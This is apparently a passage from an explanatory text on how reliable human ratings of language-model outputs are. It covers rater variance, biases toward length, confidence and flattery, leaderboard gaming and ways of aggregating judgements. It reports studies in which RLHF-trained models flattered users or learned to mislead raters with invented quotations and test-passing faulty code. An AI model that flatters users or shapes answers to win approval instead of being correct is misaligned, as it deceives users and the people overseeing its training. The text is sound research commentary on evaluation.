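Suppose a company finds average squared differences of 360, 280 and 400 on a 100-point scale. V_rater is then (400 − 360) / 2, or 20, and V_session is (400 − 280) / 2, or 60. Half of 400 is 200, so V_residual is 200 − 20 − 60, or 120. If the variance of all the scores is 300, V_item is 300 − 200, or 100.

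Averaging a response's scores divides V_rater by the number of raters, V_session by the number of sessions and V_residual by the number of judgements. The sum of these three terms is the error variance of the average score. Reliability is V_item / (V_item + error variance).

| Judgements of each response | Error variance | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater, one session | 20 + 60 + 120 = 200 | 0.33 |
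| Four raters, one session | 5 + 60 + 30 = 95 | 0.51 |
| One rater, four sessions | 20 + 15 + 30 = 65 | 0.61 |
| Four raters, each in a different session | 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 | 0.67 |

Adding sessions helps more than adding raters here because all the raters' standards shift together from day to day. Even an unlimited number of raters in one session would reach a reliability of only 0.63. The calculation assumes that the single rater doesn't remember earlier scores, because remembering them would make the repeats less useful.

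If V_rater were 60 and V_session 20, the two middle results would swap places, with four raters in one session doing better than one rater in four sessions. The last arrangement would still be best, at 0.67. A company that doesn't know which source of variance is larger can therefore give each response to different raters on different days. It would still need some repeat ratings to estimate the variances separately.

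Sessions help only if the changes affect many raters at once. If each rater drifts independently, the drift belongs in V_residual, and a judgement from a new rater reduces the error at least as much as another from the same rater. The translators in *Contrastive ESA* were usually much closer to their own earlier scores than to their colleagues', so more raters would probably help in a task like theirs.

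Shared changes also matter less when a company compares two models in the same session, because both models' scores rise or fall together. But they can mislead a company that compares this month's score with last month's, because the raters may have changed more than the model.

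## What do human ratings get wrong?

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, and hiring more of them doesn't remove an error that most of them share. If each rater has a 65% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority vote among five raters will accept it about 76% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 about 94%.

Raters accept some wrong answers, and reinforcement learning on their feedback makes this problem worse. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and raters accept 10% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the polished ones. Overall, they accept 40% of the wrong answers. Training on their feedback discourages the clumsy ones, because raters usually reject them. If 90% of the remaining wrong answers are polished, the same raters will accept 64% of them, although their skill hasn't changed.

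If a model's wrong answers become more polished after training, that could still be an improvement, provided the clumsy wrong answers have disappeared and the model gives fewer wrong answers overall. It is a problem if the model now gives polished wrong answers to questions where it used to give clumsy ones. People are less likely to notice this problem than over-optimisation against a reward model, because they like the responses more instead of less.

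### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied which faults affect a rater's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or stating something false. A different group scored each text's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

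The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misreporting what was in the prompt lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in less than 1% of the texts.

Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them or because they never checked for them. The estimated effect of factual errors on ratings is also probably too low, because unreliable labels make an effect look smaller than it is. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type of error (an AC1 agreement score of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

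In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They marked more factual errors in hesitant responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones. Hesitant responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false.

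Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but good answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone raised the scores. The errors that raters missed are better evidence because the researchers controlled the tone, though they acknowledge that their own marks were not a strictly unbiased standard.

They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. This could mean that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the two models differed in many other ways. The three researchers, two of whom worked at Cohere, describe the evidence as preliminary.

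Raters can misjudge a response even when they are asked about specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked these responses as more likely to contain false statements and to contradict themselves. Answering the wrong question doesn't make a response's claims false, so the raters' low opinion of the response probably affected how they judged its facts.

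### Length and formatting

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 115,396 votes that English-speaking users cast on Arena in 2024 and 2025. They used a language model to score the accuracy of each response from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, length, formatting and other features affected the vote.

For a user with average tastes, a response one standard deviation longer than another won 60% of the time, all else being equal. One standard deviation was roughly a threefold difference in length, judging by the spread of lengths in the data. A response with an accuracy score of 7 won 73% of the time against one with a score of 3, but a perfect 10 won only 57% of the time against a 7.

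Together, these estimates imply that extra length can make up for a small loss of accuracy but not a large one. If the response that scores 7 is also about three times as long as the perfect one, it should win about 52% of the time. A response that scores 3, with the same length advantage, should beat the perfect one only about 29% of the time.

In these votes, responses with language that Fradkin and colleagues classed as assertive did very slightly worse, and so did responses with tentative language. This is some evidence that raters don't generally prefer assertive responses, although Hosking and colleagues made a much larger change when they told models to sound authoritative throughout.

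The accuracy scores are uncertain. A second language model put 81% of responses in the same accuracy band (low, middle or high) as the first, and LLM judges have biases. If the scoring model marked as correct the same plausible falsehoods that voters believed, the votes would look more accurate than they were.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They controlled for which model wrote each response and for other features of its style. Responses with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and responses one standard deviation longer had 8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these odds correspond to win rates of about 53% and 52%. More varied vocabulary had a slightly larger association, equivalent to a win rate of 54%.

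Human ratings may partly reflect a response's appearance. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French dataset, acknowledges that some users may vote without reading both responses carefully. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of a response being preferred after a single turn, but only 3% higher odds after several turns. People who have read more of a model's work may rely less on its appearance. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

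Leaderboards can adjust for style. When Arena calculates scores from votes, it accounts for differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each model's adjusted score is an estimate of how it would do if both responses had the same style. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an analysis by the site's operator, LMArena, length had the largest coefficient, more than five times the size of any other, including those for emoji and for positive or negative tone.

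Adjusting for style can change a ranking a lot. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. The adjustment may correct for raters' bias toward style, but it also removes some credit for real quality when a longer answer is better because it is more complete.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 is well within the margin of error. They found no sign that adjusting for style made the ranking a better measure of capability, although GPT-5.3 was not among the 38 models. They recommend publishing both rankings.

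### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is harder to adjust for than length because detecting it requires information about what the user believes, not just a word count. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that raters preferred sycophantic responses to correct ones at significant rates. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score agreement with the user highly, and reinforcement learning then produces more agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear how much of the increase comes from the reward model and how much from the training algorithm.

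*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem of flattery, because the problem lies in asking which response is better. That seems too strong. A hired rater who reads someone else's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery than the person who receives it, and a company can tell hired raters to check whether the user was right.

People seem to like flattery even when it is bad for them. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic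 responses higher in quality. Fortune (2026) reported that participants also rated these responses about as objective as the others, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

OpenAI relied on ratings like these when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests before the launch generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a small group the new version and compare their reactions with other users'.

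Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no test for it in its launch process. OpenAI chose to go with users' positive reactions over the testers' unease.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

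The A/B tests correctly showed that users liked the model, but OpenAI mistakenly treated this as evidence that the model was good for them. The testers' impressions may not have been a better guide in general. Their complaint was vague, and OpenAI would have had little reason to mention it if the launch had gone well. A company that cancelled every launch that made a tester uneasy might never release anything. But OpenAI could have responded to the unease by reading more conversations before deciding.

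### Wrong answers that raters accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

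Training led raters to approve more of the models' answers but barely increased the number that were correct. Raters accepted a little under half of the wrong answers to the reading questions before training and about two-thirds afterwards. For faulty programs, the share rose from about three in ten to nearly half. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they were not making less effort.

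The trained models gave more persuasive arguments for wrong answers. They invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and they less often switched from defending one option to defending the other. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed the few tests that raters wrote. Wen and colleagues had trained the programming model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had used only two or three simple tests to check programs. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

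Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's training. The code cut the reading passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to about 87% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the exploitation did not return, so some of their other changes must have helped prevent it. They didn't repeat the human ratings, and they agree that training on human approval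 gives a model an incentive to mislead.

The original ratings are still good evidence that people short of time accept well-argued wrong answers more often than badly argued ones. They are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF adds to the problem, because a developer would normally let the model read the passage. The experiment is more relevant when the people giving feedback can't check the facts either, such as users who ask a chatbot about a contract they haven't read.

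### Public leaderboards

When a leaderboard based on votes becomes important, companies have a reason to build models that win votes. In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 model did well on Arena. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they promised to add the version that Meta had released to the public.

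Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules also gave some companies an advantage. Companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and none from academic laboratories. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models.

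Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered to show that luck could affect the result, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that private testing was open to any company. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. It also objects that a simulation showing a large gain from testing more versions used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Singh and colleagues put this gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

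On the usual scale for these scores, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a typical error of about 10. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would therefore score about 20 points above its true level. That is enough to pass several other models on a crowded leaderboard, but much less than 100.

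LMArena also argues that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive after the launch, and it promised to mark some scores as provisional until then. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck. But if the 27 versions really differ, and the company picks the one with the most appealing style, new votes from similar users will confirm the choice. Willison complained that the operators, in their first reply, had ignored the incentive this creates to game the system.

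Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena objects that this test uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different.

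### Ratings and reputation

People may also rate a model by what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each person first read a page about the model's abilities. The page described the actual model for a third of them and a better or worse one for the rest, so someone about to use GPT-3.5 might have read that it was GPT-5. They then used the model to recreate an image, write to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

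Before starting three tasks, people who had read a description of a better model rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for people who had read about a worse one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The description did not affect the quality of the work, which depended on the model they had actually used.

Morabito and colleagues found that people's opinions of the model changed most when it exceeded or fell short of their expectations, or when they became more or less confident about working with it. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change. This comparison probably favours expectations, because people reported their own expectations, confidence and opinions, while GPT-5 graded the work. Someone in a good mood could give higher ratings on all the self-reported questions without producing better work.

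The researchers suggest that the same effect could distort public leaderboards. It probably has little influence on Arena, which hides the models' names until after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Reputation could affect a vote there only if the voter recognised a model by its style. It should also matter less in an A/B test if users don't know which version they have, since both groups have heard the same things about the product. Reputation is a bigger problem when people rate models separately and know their names, for example in a customer survey.

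### When raters do catch errors

Raters agree almost perfectly about whether a model refused a request, and Arena users usually reject an answer that is badly wrong. Raters have more trouble noticing small errors and errors they could find only by checking.

Giving raters more time probably helps. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, panels of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers. People could therefore do the task, but three minutes was too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and check an argument against it.

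Tools help only if raters use them thoroughly. The programming students could run the code, but they tried only a few tests and often missed faults exposed by the dataset's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

A language model can also help by writing a critique, which is a list of possible faults for the rater to consider. For the freezer question, it could point out that response B has the physics backwards. A rater unfamiliar with the question could then look up that one claim instead of searching the whole response for a mistake. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Wen and colleagues note that most later methods of helping raters have not been tested on misleading errors.

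Critiques can also be wrong. In a 2024 OpenAI study by McAleese and colleagues, models caught more bugs in code than paid reviewers did but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models did alone, with fewer false alarms.

Whether critiques improve raters' judgements depends partly on how many answers are wrong. Suppose raters working alone accept 50% of wrong answers and reject 5% of correct ones, while raters with critiques accept 25% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones. If half of the answers are wrong, critiques reduce the share of mistaken judgements from 27.5% to 17.5%. If only a fifth are wrong, they reduce it from 14% to 13%, which may not justify the extra reading. As models improve and fewer of their answers are wrong, critiques have to contain fewer false alarms to be worth using.

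## How can ratings be made more reliable?

Most ways of improving ratings reduce the differences between raters, and a few can also reveal mistakes that all the raters make. The summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues is a useful example because the team described its procedure at every stage and reported which steps didn't help.

### Trying the task first

Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and hired a few raters to do the same. They talked through the cases where people disagreed before drafting instructions for a larger group.

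A pilot shows which questions the instructions need to settle. In one Reddit post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Summary A covers both the dresses and her troubles with the bridal party, but wrongly says she doubts whether to try dresses on. Summary B is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. Raters were told to give more weight to capturing a post's essence than to accuracy, which favours A, but also that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another.

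Trial rounds can also expose unclear wording in the guidelines. For *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 3,500 short explanations of common-sense answers. They had to clarify their guidelines several times during the trials.

A pilot also shows how fast people work, so a team can calculate the cost in advance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, plans for two raters to judge 600 responses from each of 12 models. At 25 judgements an hour, that takes 576 hours. Its designers fix the budget before they finalise the questions, then cut the number of items to fit. Once agreement reaches a set threshold, they also plan to have people check a smaller sample of the simplest items.

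### Asking better questions

Stiennon and colleagues told raters what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant for each quality and gave them examples with the researchers' own scores and explanations. For accuracy, they added a rule that a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5. This left no obvious use for a 6, so they had to explain that score in a list of common questions.

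Zouhar and colleagues defined scores by the work a translation would still need. A score of 65 to 80 means it needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it needs substantial revision before it can be used. In a small trial, they compared an earlier version of the task with one that used this scale, clearer guidelines and a tutorial. The average difference between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100. Each passage took slightly longer to score (167 seconds instead of 151), and translators' consistency with their own earlier scores stayed about the same. The researchers made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

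Yes/no checklists divide a vague judgement into smaller ones. Brassard and colleagues asked whether each explanation was well written, relevant and factual, among other things, and also asked for an overall score of one to five stars. Keeping the overall score is a good safeguard, because if an explanation passes every item but gets two stars, the checklist is probably missing something. The Remote Labor Index dropped detailed rubrics for a similar reason.

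Choosing the order in which raters read the material can also help. Stiennon and colleagues had raters read each summary and write down what they thought it meant before they saw the original post. Someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous.

Showing raters several outputs together saves time. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators spent 77.8 seconds on each passage when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 seconds when they saw three, probably because they could read the source text once for all three. Four translations took slightly longer than three, and most of the translators said that two or three was the most they could handle.

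The effect on consistency is less clear. With three translations on the screen, the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, or 15%. But the gap between the best and worst translation systems' average scores also fell, from 22.4 to 18.7 points, or 17%. The translators may have agreed more closely partly because they used a narrower range of scores. Each translator's repeated scores were no more consistent, differing by an average of 10.5 points instead of 9.7.

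Agreement can fall when raters switch to a new interface, at least at first. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a tool that highlighted a chosen word wherever it appeared in an article and its summaries. Six trained raters had spent six months picking the best of five summaries with the old interface. With the new one, they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. Average kappa for the top choice fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements. The task changed along with the interface, and the raters were less familiar with both, so the drop doesn't show that highlighting reduces agreement.

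All six raters told Gooding and colleagues that highlighting was useful, although one had never used it. The researchers suspected that some raters praised it to protect their jobs. A company that wants to know whether a feature helps should therefore record how raters use it as well as asking their opinion.

### Screening and training

Stiennon and colleagues paid new raters to complete a training course on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, raters immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. These raters could then ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements with a researcher by video call.

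A short test can exclude people who guess but can't reliably rank everyone else. Suppose a test has 25 questions with two options each, and the pass mark is 17. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, and a rater who is right 80% of the time has about a 95% chance. But a rater who is right 70% of the time will pass about two times in three.

Choosing raters for their agreement with researchers also favours people who share the researchers' tastes. That suited Stiennon and colleagues, who had defined quality by their own judgement, but it would be a poor way to choose raters meant to represent a chatbot's users.

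Stiennon and colleagues found that removing weaker data after collection did not make their reward model more accurate. They tried leaving out raters with low agreement rates, and judgements that raters had marked as less confident. The less confident judgements were less useful than the others but still of some use. The team had also been dismissing its worst raters throughout the project, so there may have been little bad data left to remove.

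The researchers were stricter about the data they used to choose between reward models. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which the rater's judgements should match the researchers' 80% of the time, and tested the reward models only on those judgements. A reward model can learn from thousands of noisy judgements because many of the errors cancel out, but noisy test judgements make it harder to tell two good models apart.

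### Shared items, known answers and drift

Most comparisons in the summarisation project had only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to calculate agreement and to find disagreements to show raters as feedback. They also occasionally judged comparisons themselves.

Items rated by several people show who disagrees with whom, but not who is right. To check accuracy, a company can mix in items with known answers, such as a response that wrongly says water shrinks when it freezes. These items are good for catching raters who aren't paying attention, but less useful for testing difficult judgements, because an item with an undisputed answer is usually easy. If the "known" answer is a matter of taste, the test only measures agreement with the person who chose that answer.

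To check whether raters' standards drifted, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between summaries from one early model and summaries written by people. A change in raters' preference between the two sources would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

This check is cheap but not very sensitive, because with 100 such comparisons in a batch, chance alone can easily move the result by ten percentage points. It would also fail to detect two raters drifting in opposite directions, which a test–retest check could detect.

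Researchers should also investigate results that surprise them. Stiennon and colleagues' raters scored the first three sentences of news articles higher than human-written summaries. The researchers read 20 cases in which the difference was at least three points and found that the raters had been right to mark the summaries down. Thirteen of the summaries left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that readers could see the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

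### Discussing disagreements

Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. If discussed and undiscussed comparisons were equally difficult, discussion resolved about four in five disagreements.

When two raters disagree and then reach agreement through discussion, one may have noticed something the other had missed, or one may have given in. Suppose two raters each choose the wrong summary 16% of the time, independently, so that they disagree on 27% of comparisons. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, they will always agree, but their final choices will still be wrong 16% of the time. If discussion leads them to the right answer in 80% of disagreements, their final choices will be wrong only 8% of the time.

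One way to test the effect of discussion is to have both raters judge a new set of comparisons separately. If they agree more often than they did on similar material before the discussion, they have probably learned a common standard. Otherwise, the discussion settled only the cases they talked about.

Discussion takes at least two people's time, so it is most worthwhile during a pilot, when one conversation can improve the instructions for thousands of later judgements, and for items where a mistake would be serious.

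### Taking a vote

A majority vote combines raters' judgements without discussion. In the summarisation project, individual raters matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched them 77%.

This is close to what independent mistakes would produce. Suppose every rater and researcher chooses the wrong summary with probability *e*. Two people will agree 72% of the time if *e* is about 0.168. The probability that a majority of three raters is wrong is then 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 0.075. The majority and a researcher should therefore agree with probability 0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168, or about 78%. Voting more than halves the raters' error rate, but agreement rises by only six points because the researcher's errors remain.

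If the three raters had always made the same mistakes, voting would have left agreement at 72%. A weaker correlation would be harder to detect. If all three raters followed the same cue, such as length, and gave the same answer on a fifth of comparisons, the majority would match the researchers 77% of the time, as observed. But the raters would also agree with one another about 78% of the time, and across the training data they agreed only 72% of the time. This suggests that the raters shared few mistakes that the researchers didn't also make. Mistakes that the researchers shared would not show up in any of these figures.

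A large panel of judges may be little more reliable than a small one if the judges tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine language models as judges and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Each extra rater usually improves reliability less than the one before. In *ACORN*, Brassard and colleagues compared smaller panels with the majority vote of all five raters and found correlations of about 0.81 for two raters, 0.89 for three and 0.91 for four. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller panels were drawn from the same five raters. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgement per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

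### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. A company could weight them by accuracy if it knew the right answers, but then it wouldn't need the raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this problem for medical records, where the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Their method estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together:

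1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Calculate how often each rater gives each label when the provisional answer is "yes", and how often when it is "no".
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that the right answer to each item is "yes".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing. An item with a 16% probability of "yes" counts as 0.16 of a "yes" and 0.84 of a "no".

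Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each check 100 responses for false statements. The last two columns give the estimated probability that a response contains one.

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Responses | Majority | After one round | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 | Yes | Over 99% | 100% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9 | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 9 | Yes | 97% | 100% |
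| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | 98% | 100% |
| Yes | No | No | 15 | No | 16% | 60% |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | No | 22% | 100% |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No | 22% | 100% |
| No | No | No | 55 | No | Under 1% | 2% |

For 28 of the 100 responses, a majority of the raters marked a false statement. Ana marked 27 of those 28 (96.4%), but also 15 of the other 72 (20.8%), so at first she looks too strict. Ben and Cara each marked 19 of the 28 (67.9%) and one of the 72 (1.4%).

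For a response that only Ana marked, step 3 compares two possibilities:

- It contains a false statement, Ana caught it, and Ben and Cara missed it: 0.28 × 0.964 × 0.321 × 0.321 = 0.028
- It doesn't, Ana was mistaken, and Ben and Cara were right: 0.72 × 0.208 × 0.986 × 0.986 = 0.146

The probability of a false statement is 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.146), or 16%. With each round, these 15 responses count more towards Ana's successes and towards Ben's and Cara's misses. The estimates eventually settle at 40 responses with false statements. Ana catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 10% of the other responses. Ben and Cara each catch half and wrongly mark none of the others.

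Ben and Cara each marked 20 responses but had only 10 in common. Each caught only half of what the other caught, so both must be missing a lot.

The counts in this example are what raters with exactly those error rates would produce, so the right answers are known. The majority vote misses false statements in 12 responses, and these are its only errors. The Dawid–Skene method is wrong about seven responses. It flags six that contain no false statements and misses one that does.

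The method also accounts for how common each answer is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters choose the first label and a more accurate rater chooses the second. If the second label is right for 80% of all items, it has an 89% chance of being right for this one, even though two of the three raters chose the first. If the two labels were equally common, the chance would be 66%.

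The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cara had copied each other, it would have treated their agreement as evidence that they were accurate and that Ana was wrong. With three raters and two labels, this can't be detected from the data, because there are seven independent counts and seven quantities to estimate, so the method can fit almost any table perfectly.

Recent evidence on how much the method helps is mixed. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no raters were deliberately wrong, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters failed to mark right labels more often than they marked wrong ones. But the raters were simulated and made independent mistakes, which is the ideal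 case. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a simple majority vote did better than the method with 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters.

The basic method also treats all items with the same right answer as equally difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each item but assumes that a rater is equally likely to make either kind of mistake. GLAD would therefore fit Ben and Cara badly.

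Items with known answers make estimates of raters' error rates more reliable, because they provide some evidence that doesn't depend on raters agreeing with one another. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of models that process video and sound, held the answers to a trusted set of items fixed and used raters' mistakes on those items as the starting estimates of their error rates.

### More items or more raters?

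A company that can afford 600 judgements could have one person judge each of 600 items, or ten people judge each of 60. For comparing two models' average quality, the error variance of the result is roughly

V_item / N + V_rating / (N × K)

Here N is the number of items and K the number of raters per item. V_item is how much the difference between the models varies from one item to another, and V_rating is the extra variation in a single judgement. A fixed budget keeps N × K constant, so using more raters per item means using fewer items. This increases the first term, V_item/N, and leaves the second, V_rating/(N × K), unchanged. If V_item is 1 and V_rating is 2, the typical error is 0.07 with one rater per item, 0.09 with three and 0.14 with ten.

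One rater per item is therefore best if items are free. If they aren't, the most efficient number of raters is

K = √[(cost of an item / cost of a judgement) × (V_rating / V_item)]

If a specialist charges $36 to write a difficult medical question and each judgement costs $4, K is √(9 × 2), or about four.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings of translations to simulate repeated evaluations and check whether the differences found in one also appeared in the next. They recommend using one rater per item, having the same person judge every system's output for a given text, and giving raters equal amounts of work.

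Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) recommend many more raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, they simulated evaluations of two models that label texts, for example as safe or unsafe, to find the smallest number of ratings that would show which model was better. One model reproduced the full range of raters' answers, and the other was a slightly distorted copy of it.

In *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), the best number of raters per conversation depended on how the researchers scored the models. They used data from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations. When they scored models by how often they matched the most common label, it took 1,000 ratings to tell the models apart, and one rater per conversation was best. When they compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of raters' answers, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 raters per conversation. Korn and Welty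 therefore advise using more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

This is reasonable advice for measuring how much people disagree about an item, which is impossible with one rater. But 500 ratings with 80 raters per conversation cover only about six conversations. That few items could be enough in the simulation because it drew them all from one simple distribution, but six real conversations could not represent everything people ask a chatbot. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so adding raters added data about the models too. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested their results on newly collected ratings.

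*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), accounted for the same people judging many items. For a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to compare models by how well they matched the most common label rose from 500 to 2,500. So a company that follows the advice to use one rater per item should still spread the work over many people.

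### Higher agreement without better ratings

A company can raise agreement among raters by asking a narrower question. If it replaces "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response contain a list?", raters will agree almost perfectly, but their answers will be a poor measure of helpfulness.

Selecting comparisons on which people agree can also change which qualities a reward model learns to recognise. Gooding and Mansoor compared their reward models' scores with experts' ratings of summaries. The model trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement had a rank correlation with the experts of 0.75 on factual consistency but only 0.35 on coherence. The model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels had correlations of 0.35 on factual consistency and 0.54 on coherence.

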